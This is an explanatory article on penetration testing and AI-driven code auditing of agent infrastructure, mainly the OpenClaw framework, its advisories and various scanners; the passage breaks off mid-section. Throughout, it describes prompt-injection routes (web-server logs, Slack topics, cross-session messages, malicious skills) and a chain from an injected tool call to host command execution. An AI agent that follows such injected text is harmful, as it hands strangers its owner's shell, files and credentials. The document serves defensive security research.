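# Automated penetration testing of open-source AI agent infrastructure: methods, coverage and limits

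## What is AI agent infrastructure, and what does it mean to penetration-test it?

An AI agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, memory, messages and a host computer, so that the model's output can trigger actions such as running a command or editing a file. Agent infrastructure is the wider set of programs that these frameworks depend on: the servers that run the models, the servers that offer tools, and the web consoles for managing both. Much of it is new and open source. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing the AI Agent* that individuals and small teams with limited security expertise often run it, frequently on machines reachable from untrusted networks. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to learn whether its defences work.

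OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, shows how the parts fit together. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and became OpenClaw at the end of that month. Its owner talks to it through ordinary messaging apps, and it can use the shell, files and browser of the machine it runs on. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) counted 470 security advisories against it by mid-April 2026 and sorted them by component.

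### One message through OpenClaw

Suppose the owner uses Telegram on a phone to ask the agent why a web server at home is slow today. To answer, the agent has to search the server's log.

The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that links OpenClaw to one messaging platform. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted senders, identifies the conversation the message belongs to, and passes it on. Here the message crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests from a less trusted party reach a more privileged part of the system. Anyone on Telegram can message the bot, but only a few people should be able to give it tasks.

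The next component is the gateway, the program at the centre of the installation. It authenticates whatever connects to it, queues messages so that two in the same conversation do not collide, and holds commands awaiting approval. Nearly all traffic between the other components passes through it, so an attacker who controls the gateway can reach all of them.

The gateway starts a run of the agent runtime. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the order of a run as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. During context assembly, the runtime combines the owner's question, the standing instructions, the conversation so far and any installed extensions into one prompt. It then sends the prompt to a model provider, which may be a commercial service or a model on the owner's hardware.

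Before answering, the model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with certain arguments. In this case, the call is for a shell command that searches the log. The runtime checks the arguments against the tool's declared format. It carries out some calls itself, such as fetching a web page, and sends host commands back through the gateway to a local execution process. That process compares the command with its rules, checks whether it needs approval, and runs it in an isolated container or directly on the host.

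The search output then goes back into the prompt, including text that never passed a sender check. A web server's log contains strings that strangers put in their requests. If the model follows one of those strings as an instruction, the stranger has achieved prompt injection without having to get past the channel adapter. The model may call more tools before it replies. The runtime saves the exchange, so hostile text can also influence a later turn.

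In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew a data-flow diagram of OpenClaw to decide what to audit. Its three main boundaries are where user input enters the agent's core, where the core passes work to tools and skills, and where the agent connects out to the network. They used these boundaries to derive five questions for an auditor, which the table compares with the web-server example.

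| Point on the route | Question for the auditor | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A request reaches the agent | May this caller use this function? | Is the sender really the owner? |
| The runtime builds the prompt | Is this text safe among trusted instructions? | Do strangers' log entries reach the model as if the owner had written them? |
| A tool call becomes an operation | Is this argument safe to execute? | Could the search term carry a second command? |
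| The operation runs | Does it stay inside its permitted area? | Can the search read files outside the log folder? |
| Something leaves the system | May this address, log line or error message go out? | Does the reply include a password from the log? |

The underlying faults are also common in ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues argue that they are more serious here because every stage of the runtime has the same privileges on the host, so no internal boundary contains a mistake in any one stage.

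A project's trust model states whom it trusts with what. Testers who assume different trust models can disagree about whether something is a flaw. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model* (September 2026 version), each gateway supports one trust boundary, around either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares its authority over those tools, and mutually hostile users need separate gateways. A tester who shows that one teammate can read another's conversation has therefore reproduced intended behaviour, though it might look alarming in a different product.

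### What extends the agent and what restrains it

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for describing and calling tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The model treats the description as trusted context, so a malicious description can steer the model's behavior. The code behind the tool can also have ordinary bugs.

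Skills are installable packages of instructions and, often, code. In OpenClaw, a skill is a folder with a text file that teaches the agent how to do something, and a public registry called ClawHub distributes these folders. OpenClaw's *Skills* advises owners to treat third-party skills as untrusted code. But according to Suwansathit and colleagues, the runtime treats a skill as a trusted source of instructions once it is loaded. Much of the protection therefore depends on the owner reading the package before installing it.

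A sandbox is an isolated environment, usually a container, that limits which files and processes a tool can access. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* page described the sandbox as off by default and "not a perfect security boundary". Even with the sandbox on, the gateway and any tools the owner has exempted run on the host.

Command allowlists name the programs that an agent may run on the host. In the stricter settings that OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes, a command runs only if the general policy and the allowlist both allow it and, where the owner requires approval, a person approves it. OpenClaw's developers regard allowlists as a guard against accidents and recommend sandboxing and separate hosts for strong isolation. By default, OpenClaw runs host commands without asking, so a tester can attack the allowlist only on a machine where the owner has turned it on.

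### Four activities that people call testing

AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source tool that Yang and colleagues built at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, offers four quite different procedures through one server. People often call all of them security testing, or even penetration testing.

Version matching identifies which product and release a server runs and looks that release up in a list of known flaws. AI-Infra-Guard has more than 1,400 rules for doing this, covering over 75 AI components. The method is quick and repeatable, but it depends on versions that a program can put in order, and AI projects often don't follow the usual numbering. For example, llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, uses bare build numbers, and other projects publish a "latest" release that keeps changing. Version matching also cannot find uncatalogued flaws.

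Source-code auditing means looking for flaws in code without running it. The auditor, whether a person, a set of rules or a language model, traces data from a point an outsider can influence to a point where the program does something privileged, and checks for adequate safeguards between them. An audit can find previously unknown flaws, but the auditor can misjudge how the program behaves once it is installed and configured.

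Attacking a running system means sending real requests to a live copy and observing the effects. For an agent, these requests may be ordinary conversation. One module of AI-Infra-Guard uses only multi-turn dialogue to try to make a deployed agent disclose credentials, misuse its tools or take actions the caller isn't authorized to take.

The remaining activity measures how a model responds to hostile prompts. The tester takes a collection of harmful requests, disguises them using a library of rewriting techniques, sends them to the model and has a second model judge the replies. This produces an attack success rate for the model but does not test the framework's code. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a model's refusal does not help if the parser strips it out.

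The standard reference for the strict meaning of penetration testing is *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by NIST, the US standards institute. It separates examination, which means reviewing and analysing a system, from testing, which means exercising the system and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. Penetration testing is a kind of testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to get around a system's security features. They exploit a flaw to confirm it, whereas a vulnerability scanner checks only whether a flaw may exist.

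By that definition, only the attack on a running system is penetration testing. Version matching can be part of a penetration test, because the NIST guide places scanning in the discovery phase, before the attack. A code audit can lead to a penetration test when the auditor exploits a suspected flaw on a live installation. A hostile prompt that only makes a bare model write something forbidden does not count, because it breaches no system, but the same prompt would count if it made a running agent execute a command outside its sandbox. OpenClaw's maintainers use a similar criterion and close reports of prompt injection that involve no bypass of policy, authentication or sandbox.

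### What makes a tester agentic

A conventional scanner runs checks that its developers wrote in advance. It sends a prepared probe, compares the response with a stored signature and reports any match. Some scanners choose later probes based on earlier responses, but they still follow fixed rules. As a result, according to Scarfone and colleagues, scanners miss weaknesses that their signatures don't cover. They also tend to treat each weakness in isolation, so they can rate several flaws as low risk even when an attacker could combine them to cause serious harm.

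An agentic tester replaces the fixed sequence with a loop. *Agent Loop*, from the documentation of the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes a cycle in which the model reasons about the input and selects a tool, the program runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model, which reasons again. In a security test, the tools might be a code search, a web client and a shell on a test machine. After the scanner reports an old gateway release, an agentic tester could read the source for that release, notice a function that appears to skip the permission check, send a request to it, learn from the error message that the request lacked a field, and try again.

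Human penetration testers have always worked this way. The NIST guide's diagram of penetration testing includes an arrow from attack back to discovery, because each bit of access shows the tester something new. A language model can repeat this loop many times without a person choosing each step. An automated assessment is one in which an AI system chooses and carries out most of the steps. Human specialists lead a manual audit, though they may well use such tools.

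This flexibility makes results less repeatable. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same response, but a model may take a different path on a second run and miss a flaw it found on the first. For this reason, Yang and colleagues keep fixed rules for version matching. Their auditor for MCP servers combines the two approaches. People write the detection criteria in ordinary language, and a model works out how to apply them to unfamiliar code.

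The tester and its target are often the same kind of program. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* lists the Hermes agent's core jobs, which include assembling prompts, calling models, executing tool calls and maintaining session history. A penetration-testing agent needs to do all of these too.

### The vocabulary of a finding

A finding is one claimed flaw in a tool's or auditor's report. Validating it means showing that the flaw can be reproduced and crosses a trust boundary in a stated configuration. If the project accepts the report, it publishes an advisory, which describes the flaw and usually names the affected and fixed versions.

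An advisory often has two kinds of label. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one flaw listed in a public catalogue. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies the type of mistake, which thousands of CVEs can share. For instance, CWE-94 is code injection, and CWE-502 is the unsafe loading of stored data.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-28463* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's command allowlist. The allowlist checked one form of a command while the shell ran another, which exposed local files. GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026) describes the same flaw under its GitHub advisory number, so anyone who adds up both lists counts it twice. The flaw affects only installations that use the allowlist, but version matching alone would flag every copy of an affected release.

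Severity ratings usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on properties such as how an attacker reaches it, what access the attacker needs beforehand and how much damage follows. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical. A base score describes the flaw in general, and the danger to a particular installation may be quite different. Scarfone and colleagues make the same point about scanners' own ratings. A scanner may rate a file server that sends passwords unencrypted as a moderate risk, but if the server is public and uses no passwords, the real risk is much lower.

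Precision and recall measure how well a tool performs. Precision is the share of its findings that are real flaws, and recall is the share of a known set of real flaws that it reports. Suppose a framework has 20 known flaws and a tool produces 30 findings. Twelve match known flaws, three are real flaws that nobody had recorded, and 15 are false alarms. Precision is 15 out of 30, or 50%. Recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%, because the three new flaws were not in the known set. Neither ratio measures how many flaws remain undiscovered.

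A tool can usually raise its recall by reporting more freely, but this lowers its precision, and reporting more cautiously has the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues wrote analysis rules for agent frameworks and tested them on 217 held-out OpenClaw advisories. One analysis engine's recall rose from 13.8% with its standard security rules to 75.1% with the new ones. On live code, the new rules had low precision, and people had to do a lot of sorting by hand.

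## Where do open-source agent frameworks have security flaws?

Just over half of the 470 security advisories published for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 concern the gateway and the channel adapters. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories into ten attack surfaces, according to the interface at which the vulnerable operation takes place. They also divided an attack into six stages, from first access to damage on the host, and marked the stages at which an attacker could use each surface. Five of the stages come from ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attacker behaviour. For agents, they added context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model reads so that it issues the tool calls the attacker wants.

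They counted the advisories on each surface at two dates:

| Surface | What it covers | February 2026 | April 2026 | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connections, logins and permissions at the central program | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel inputs | Messages and events from chat platforms | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Allowlists and approvals for host commands | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
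| Tool dispatch | The step from a tool call to a file, browser or shell operation | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | The sandbox around tools | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Installing and loading extensions | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Agent context | Everything the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system | The machine's own shell, files and network | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider | The connection to the model | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
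| Other agents | Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway also has the largest number of severe flaws, with 7 rated Critical and 47 rated High. The container boundary has a third as many advisories, but a similar share of them are severe (2 Critical and 14 High). The channel advisories are spread across 15 separate adapters, about eight for each, whereas the gateway is a single program.

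### The same check, written many times

OpenClaw's developers enforced trust separately at each call site, where one part of the code calls another. As a result, the channel adapters, which connect OpenClaw to chat platforms, repeated the same mistakes. A chat platform gives every account a permanent identifier and a name that the user can change. In 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot, the adapter checked the changeable name against the owner's list of permitted senders, so a stranger could get in by taking a permitted person's name. This happened on Telegram, Discord, Google Chat, Matrix and other platforms. Another ten advisories describe adapters that accepted incoming events without properly verifying that the platform had sent them.

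Ordinary software testing didn't catch this. The Telegram adapter had an automated test confirming that a match by username let the sender in, which the developers considered a feature. Their fix kept the test and reversed its expected result. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. A mistake in that check would affect every platform at once, but reviewers would have only one piece of code to check.

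In a related flaw, OpenClaw's sandbox passed container settings directly to Docker, the program that runs the containers, because its developers assumed the settings came from the owner. A malicious plugin or manipulated agent that could change those settings could have given the container access to the host. The fix added 691 lines and removed six, because OpenClaw had relied on Docker's defaults for isolation and had no checks of its own.

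Because similar flaws recur, testers can use a known flaw to search for others. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their tool one published flaw in OpenClaw's command allowlist and had it look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the project. It found three, in the command path, the access rules for Discord voice channels and the Android app. The tool found the Android flaw only after people had corrected its map of the code.

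### Judging a command by its text

OpenClaw's command allowlist checks the text of a command before the shell interprets it using more complicated rules. If the shell interprets the text differently from the allowlist, as in CVE-2026-28463, the machine may do something the allowlist does not permit.

Between 22 and 24 February, the developers patched three such differences. One involved how a shell joins lines, another involved a program that bundles many smaller programs, and the third involved abbreviated option names. The developers handled them as unrelated bugs and had to write a new module for the bundled programs. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that a command can be identified from its text alone. They suggest running permitted programs directly, without a shell, which would remove the second interpretation. GitLab also reproduces an advisory about a further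 case, in which the allowlist did not account for how the Windows command interpreter reads special characters.

### Moderate flaws that add up

The gateway advisories include three weaknesses, individually rated Moderate or High, that together let an attacker get from a model's tool call to control of the host. Two of them, one in the code for outgoing messages and the other in an agent tool, let a caller choose the address that OpenClaw's gateway client connected to. The client sends its access token when it connects, so that address could receive it. The third let a token holder rewrite the list of approved commands through a route intended for running commands. An attacker could then approve a program of their choice and have the agent run it with full privileges.

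Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed this chain from the code before and after the patches. The attacker needs no credentials at the start but must influence the agent's first tool call, for instance through prompt injection. Fixing the approval weakness alone would have broken this chain. Noticing it is harder, because each assumption was reasonable within its own component and no single check followed a request from the model to the shell. Counting the weaknesses is also difficult, since the study's references list the three under two advisory numbers.

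### What the February count missed

In February, command policy was the largest surface, with 24.2% of the advisories. By April it had fallen to third. Of the 280 advisories added in between, 165 concerned the gateway or the channels and 31 concerned command policy. A team that had divided its testing effort according to the February figures would have tested command policy most and not tested the host system, the model provider or communication between agents, all of which had advisories by April.

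The early zeros therefore reflect where people had looked. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories up to 16 February. Another 150 followed by the end of that month, and 247 more in March and the first half of April, as more researchers joined and the project's disclosure process matured. The code was changing too, so the shift between surfaces may partly reflect new features and earlier repairs. The counts aren't enough to separate these causes, and they are a poor guide to how many flaws remain on any surface.

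Advisories also miss some kinds of harm. Only 28 of the 470 advisories concern plugins and skills, yet *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it audited on ClawHub, and that the total later reached 1,184. A malicious package can do harm without exploiting a coding mistake in OpenClaw, so it often produces no advisory. One skill that Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed posed as a finance tool and had the agent pass on instructions to install malware. The attack did not involve the command policy, and it is publicly recorded in an ordinary GitHub issue.

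The total also varies by source. Li and colleagues cite public trackers that listed somewhat over 100 OpenClaw advisories by April 2026, far fewer than 470.

### Familiar mistakes, and a few new ones

Most of the flaws are of types that security specialists knew long before language models. The February snapshot contained 30 advisories on how OpenClaw handles files and processes. Eight covered path traversal, which means reaching files outside the permitted folder. Seven covered ways to bypass protection against server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker can't reach directly. Another seven covered flaws that let an attacker exhaust memory or other resources, and eight covered flaws that let unsafe text into privileged operations on the host. Missing authorization is also common. GitLab's list includes a browser-control server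 that started without requiring a login and a chat command that let a client approve host commands without permission to do so.

The wider ecosystem looks similar. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software, including LangChain, a widely used library for building agents. The most frequent weakness types were:

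- code injection (24);
- command injection, under two CWE numbers (22 and 19);
- unsafe loading of stored data (22);
- cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser (19);
- path traversal (18).

The researchers found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models, partly because CWE labels don't record how an attacker reaches a mistake. To capture that, they relabelled 100 of the advisories using a list of language-model risks from OWASP, a security nonprofit. Thirty-seven fitted more than one category, and seven combined prompt injection, careless handling of the model's output and an agent with excessive permissions.

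Reports from OpenClaw's users and developers also fall mostly into long-known categories of weakness. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) assigned 521 weakness labels to 180 GitHub issues and 162 Reddit posts. Most labels concerned access control, exposed data, injection or unsafe execution. The labels classify what people reported, which may not always be an exploitable flaw. The reports also include deployment problems that code advisories tend to omit, such as owners exposing the gateway to the internet or switching off the sandbox.

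Any text that an agent's model reads can act as an instruction, whereas a conventional program would handle the same text as data. One OpenClaw advisory describes how a Slack channel's topic and description could enter the model's standing instructions. In another, OpenClaw stored messages from one agent session to another as if the user had typed them, so an attacker who influenced one session could give orders in the other. The developers fixed this by recording where each message came from. A code reviewer looking for dangerous function calls could easily miss these flaws.

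Standard vulnerability labels can hide whether an attack steers the model or exploits an older kind of software flaw. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 CVEs from tests of coding agents, six of them labelled "code injection". In five of the six, hostile text in a project's documentation, code comments, coding guidelines or tool replies steers the model. The sixth is the older fault of loading untrusted code. Two of the 12 CVEs describe nearly the same event, in which an agent writes insecure database code after reading a hostile guideline, but the official record classifies it as SQL injection in the agent Aider and code injection in MetaGPT. OpenClaw's maintainers might have rejected some of these reports, because they don't accept reports of prompt injection unless it bypasses a policy, login or sandbox.

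That policy also complicates comparison with academic research. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. Two-thirds dealt with attacks on what the model perceives, such as prompt injection, and 4.7% with flaws in how agents act, such as tool misuse and sandbox escape. OpenClaw's advisories have the opposite emphasis, with only 2.3% concerning the agent's context. Researchers seem to have neglected the code around the model, but the 2.3% doesn't measure how often prompt injection succeeds.

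### How far does one project generalize?

The proportions of flaws in OpenClaw's components don't apply directly to other frameworks. A quarter of OpenClaw's flaws are in channel adapters, which a coding assistant without chat channels doesn't have. Dong and colleagues found that OpenClaw was slightly less similar to the other agent projects in their sample than those projects were to one another. But they also found many imitators, judging 36 of 53 agent projects created on GitHub in February 2026 to be similar to OpenClaw.

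The same types of mistake recur across projects. Dong and colleagues gathered 251 flaws disclosed since January 2024 in 18 AI infrastructure projects and looked for cases where the same mechanism recurred in the same kind of component. SSRF through an attacker-supplied address appeared 11 times across seven projects, and access-control bypasses appeared 13 times across four. LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data, had more than 17 variants of SQL injection in its separate database modules, much like the repeated identity mistake in OpenClaw's adapters. Starting from known flaws in other projects, their tool found SSRF in Microsoft's AutoGen and in Langflow, a visual builder for agents, and query injection in LangChain's community integrations.

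Counts per framework are harder to interpret, because a low count may reflect the tool used for testing. Lv and colleagues triggered 44 flaws in running copies of five coding agents: 12 in Goose, 10 in Roo-Code, 8 each in Aider and Cline, and 6 in MetaGPT. Roo-Code has about ten times as much code as Aider, but they triggered only two more flaws in it. When they compared three tools on Langflow, their own found 11 flaws, a second found three and a third found none.

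Command injection makes up a larger share of the flaws in MCP servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 disclosed flaws in 45 servers, including 27 command injections, 9 path traversals and 6 cases of unauthorized access. This fits how the servers work, since many wrap an existing program and pass it arguments that a model has written. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) counted 24 flaws across the whole MCP ecosystem, with 11 in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in development kits. It attributed 18 of the 24 to insufficient input checks.

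These two samples overlap, so their totals should not be added together. Both teams searched public CVE records for "MCP" up to February 2026, and their searches returned 116 and 119 results. Shi et al. judged 35 of theirs to be flaws in open-source MCP servers and took the other 18 flaws in their sample of 53 from GitHub issues. He et al. kept only 11 server flaws. The counts probably differ because the teams used different criteria for what qualified as an MCP server and how complete a record had to be.

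Disclosed flaws also don't show what share of servers are flawed, because nobody knows how many servers people examined without finding anything. Scans of a defined set of servers give a better estimate. Hasan and colleagues analysed the code of 1,899 open-source servers and, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), found general security flaws in 7.2% and tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description) in 5.5%.

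In July 2026, for *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) sent requests to 414 running servers on the public internet and found 68 reportable flaws, including SQL injection, SSRF and path traversal. Nearly 92% of the servers did not use OAuth, the login standard that MCP treats as optional. Lacking OAuth is a weakness only where the operator meant to restrict access to something on the server, and some servers are presumably public on purpose. The set of servers online also changes quickly. Of 464 servers that Padilla had confirmed in one round of measurement, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

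## How does an AI tool audit a framework's source code?

A language model cannot open a file or search a folder by itself. An AI code auditor therefore consists of a model and a harness, the surrounding program that supplies tools, limits how long the model works and turns its answers into a report. AI-Infra-Guard's auditor for MCP servers is a good example because it is open source and Yang and colleagues explain its design in detail. Its static mode starts from source code, and it can also probe a live server.

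### From a repository to a list of findings

A separate agent carries out each of the audit's three stages. The first collects information about the project. The second receives the first agent's account and searches the code for flaws. The third reviews the candidate flaws, removes those it classifies as false and produces the final list. A diagram of the pipeline also shows the third agent checking dependencies and testing risks on a sandboxed copy of the server.

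Within a stage, the agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it declares the stage complete or reaches a fixed number of rounds. For example, when auditing a server that offers an image conversion tool, the agent might search for places where the code starts another program and find one in a helper file. It opens the file, sees that the image's name is passed in as a parameter, and searches for the code that calls the helper. The limit on rounds controls the cost, but an agent that reaches it may leave relevant files unread.

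The agent has four tools. The first reads files and rejects any path outside the repository, which gives the auditor some protection from hostile code. The second runs shell commands, mostly to search for sensitive patterns. The third lets the model write out its reasoning, and the fourth lets it mark the stage as finished.

Everything the agent reads is added to its conversation, but the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the conversation reaches a set fraction of that limit, the harness replaces the older exchanges with a structured summary and keeps the latest few word for word. The summary keeps the most detail about the current focus and unresolved errors, and the least about design rationale and completed work. This lets the agent audit a repository far larger than the model's limit. However, the summary may omit a detail that seemed harmless early in the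 audit but becomes important when the agent reads another file.

AI-Infra-Guard can also use different models for different jobs. By default, it uses a strong reasoning model to judge flaws, a code model to read the implementation, and faster, cheaper models to filter.

The second agent's instructions contain the plain-language criteria for detecting ten patterns. Some are familiar from any code review, such as command injection, authentication bypass and hardcoded secrets. Others, such as tool shadowing, exist only because a model reads tool descriptions. In tool shadowing, one tool redefines another or hides instructions in its description. Each pattern has a definition, examples of suspicious code and conditions under which the model should not report a flaw.

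For command injection, the model looks for data that travels from a network request to a function that runs a command. If the command comes from arguments typed on the server's own machine, the model should drop the finding or lower its severity. All ten patterns follow this principle, so the auditor concentrates on flaws that a remote attacker can trigger. It might leave out a flaw that lets one local user take over another's account, which could be serious on a shared machine. The exclusions take up a large part of each pattern because, according to Yang and colleagues, over-reporting is the main way model-based auditors fail.

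The final agent writes each finding in a fixed format, with a title, a description of the evidence, a risk type, a severity and a suggested repair. The harness extracts these fields and discards any finding that lacks a required one. This check ensures that other software can process the report, but it doesn't catch false findings that have all the required fields.

Tencent Zhuque Lab announced in September 2025 that the scanner had found more than 4,000 issues in thousands of MCP projects. This count is the developer's own and doesn't show how many of the issues were real. Yang and colleagues report neither precision nor recall for the MCP auditor.

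### Following a file name through OpenClaw

Many of the flaws these tools look for are taint-style flaws, which Shi and colleagues define as untrusted input flowing into a sensitive operation. Auditors use "source" for the point where the data enters and "sink" for the sensitive operation.

OpenClaw's `apply_patch` tool had a flaw of this kind. The tool lets the model edit files by supplying a patch, a piece of text that names each file and describes the changes. Kennedy (2026), in *AI SAST Finding*, explains how an analysis engine from the security company Endor Labs traced the file name through the code. (SAST stands for static application security testing, a form of source-code auditing.)

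| Step | Code | What happens to the file name |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Arguments of `apply_patch` | It arrives inside the patch text |
| Parsing | `parsePatchText` | The code separates it from the changes |
| Choice of branch | `resolvePatchPath` | The code checks whether the owner has configured a sandbox folder |
| With a sandbox folder | `assertSandboxPath` | The code rejects a name that leads outside the folder |
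| Without one | `resolvePathFromCwd` | The code turns the name into a full path, wherever it leads |
| Sink | File write or delete | OpenClaw changes the file at that path |

The unchecked branch was the default when OpenClaw ran directly on a computer instead of in a container. The missing check created a path traversal flaw with a severity score of 8.8. OpenClaw's developers fixed it by confining that branch to the agent's workspace unless the owner chooses otherwise.

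Read in isolation, `assertSandboxPath` looks like a working safeguard and the final write looks like an ordinary file operation. An auditor has to connect the branch, the default setting and the write to recognize the flaw.

A conventional analyser can also follow data through several functions if somebody has told it which inputs are untrusted (sources), which operations are dangerous (sinks) and which functions count as checks. An auditing model has to infer much of this from the code. Here it has to recognize that the patch text is untrusted even though it comes from the agent's own model. Rules for web applications usually treat the fields of a web request as the source, but prompt injection can make the arguments a model writes hostile too. Shi and colleagues describe model output as a possible new source of untrusted input for old kinds of sink.

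The auditor also has to recognize that converting a short file name into a full path doesn't make it safe, even if the helper's name suggests it does. It has to account for the tool's purpose too. `apply_patch` exists to write files, so the write itself can't be the fault. The sandbox branch suggests that the developers wanted to keep edits inside a folder, and a model can use that to judge the other branch. The model can also err by inferring a check that isn't there or by treating a trusted setting as attacker-controlled.

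Engineers can write some of this knowledge into an analyser. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) points out that general-purpose templates fit MCP servers badly, because the source is usually the decoded arguments of a tool call. Harmful data can also flow the other way, when a tool fetches a hostile web page and returns its text to the model. The paper's analyser, MCP-BiFlow, therefore finds where each tool begins in the code and then follows data both into and out of it. On 15,452 repositories it produced 549 groups of candidate flaws, from which human reviewers confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

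Some routes don't exist in the source code because a model may pass one tool's output to another, even when the tools come from different developers and neither program mentions the other. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes SCAN-MCP, which analyses each tool separately and then builds a graph of possible dependencies between them. SCAN-MCP covered 10,121 servers and 90,200 tools, and separated the flaws it had confirmed in a sandbox from those it had only reported. The graph shows which combinations are possible, but the model's output at run time determines which ones occur.

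In the OpenClaw example, the engine traced the route on 3 February 2026, and Kennedy manually produced a working demonstration the next day. An attacker couldn't call `apply_patch` directly and had to get the model to call it. Kennedy showed that this was possible, although the results varied between attempts, and the check still blocked the write on installations with a sandbox folder. The attacker also needed a valid access token. Code alone doesn't show whether a project trusts token holders, but OpenClaw's developers accepted the report and published an advisory.

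### What the companies disclose

Endor Labs reported seven flaws in OpenClaw, including this one. Kennedy identifies the source, the intermediate functions and the sink, so other people can check the reasoning against the code. Kennedy doesn't name the models in the engine or say how many of the engine's other OpenClaw candidates were false positives.

Endor Labs also argues that traditional tools built for ordinary web applications can't identify flaws in the flow from model to tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. This may be true of their standard rules, but the analysis rules that Zhang and colleagues wrote for agent frameworks found most of the held-out OpenClaw flaws they were tested on. In its own benchmark, Endor Labs reports a recall of 43.5% for its engine, the highest in the test, and a combined score that implies a precision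 of about 50%. The coding agents Codex and Claude were more precise on their own, at 85.9% and 71.8%, but missed more flaws.

The system used by Praetorian, another security company, starts with the changes between two versions of a program. According to Praetorian, it first discards harmless changes, such as documentation edits, and looks for security problems in the rest. It then traces data flows to remove false alarms and tries to write a working exploit for each remaining candidate. Praetorian says the system found two flaws in OpenClaw, both in the browser-control component.

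Auditing the changes between versions reduces the amount of code to read and suits a project that releases often. However, a flaw that was present in the first version examined won't appear as a change later. A small edit can also make an old, unsafe function reachable, and the auditor will notice this only if it reads the old function too. Praetorian's own tests support this concern, because its models did better on complex flaws when they could analyse more of the code together.

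Praetorian claims "70% detection accuracy" on a set of known flaws. It doesn't name the models or the flaws, or define accuracy. If the figure is recall, it doesn't measure false alarms.

AISLE discloses less about its method. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort attributes 15 OpenClaw flaws to the company's "autonomous AI system". Most let someone bypass a check on who may use the agent, and at least one again comes from trusting a display name that can be changed. These flaws are hard to describe as a route to a dangerous operation, because the operation may be normal for an authorized user, so the auditor has to work out who should have been allowed to request it.

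Fort doesn't explain how AISLE's system does this, which models it uses or how many false candidates it produces. The public advisories, which credit three staff members, are good evidence that the flaws are real, but they can't show how much of the work the system did alone. In *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis*, the 360 Vulnerability Research Institute also claims full automation for its proprietary agent and reports more than 20 flaws in OpenClaw-related products.

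| Tool or company | Starting point | Who or what confirms a finding | Missing from its account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Infra-Guard | An MCP server's repository | A review agent | Precision and recall of the MCP auditor |
| Endor Labs | Data flows through the code | A person who writes an exploit | Models and false alarms on OpenClaw |
| Praetorian | Changes between versions | An automated attempt at an exploit | Models, test set and false alarms |
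| AISLE | OpenClaw's codebase | Not stated | Stages, models, false alarms and the role of staff |

### How much the auditor should know in advance

These accounts don't show which part of a tool is responsible for its results, but an experiment that changes one part and keeps the others fixed can. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports such an experiment with DeepSec, an open-source harness from Vercel Labs. The target was the code of a gateway that passes requests to language models. Its flaws were not yet public, so the models used in the audit could not have learned of them from published advisories.

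DeepSec first uses text patterns to select files that might contain flaws, about 150 in this case. An agent examines those files, and the same model then rechecks its findings in a new session. Galea Curmi and Wilde counted a flaw as confirmed only after a model from a different family had reviewed it and a demonstration of the flaw had worked on a local copy.

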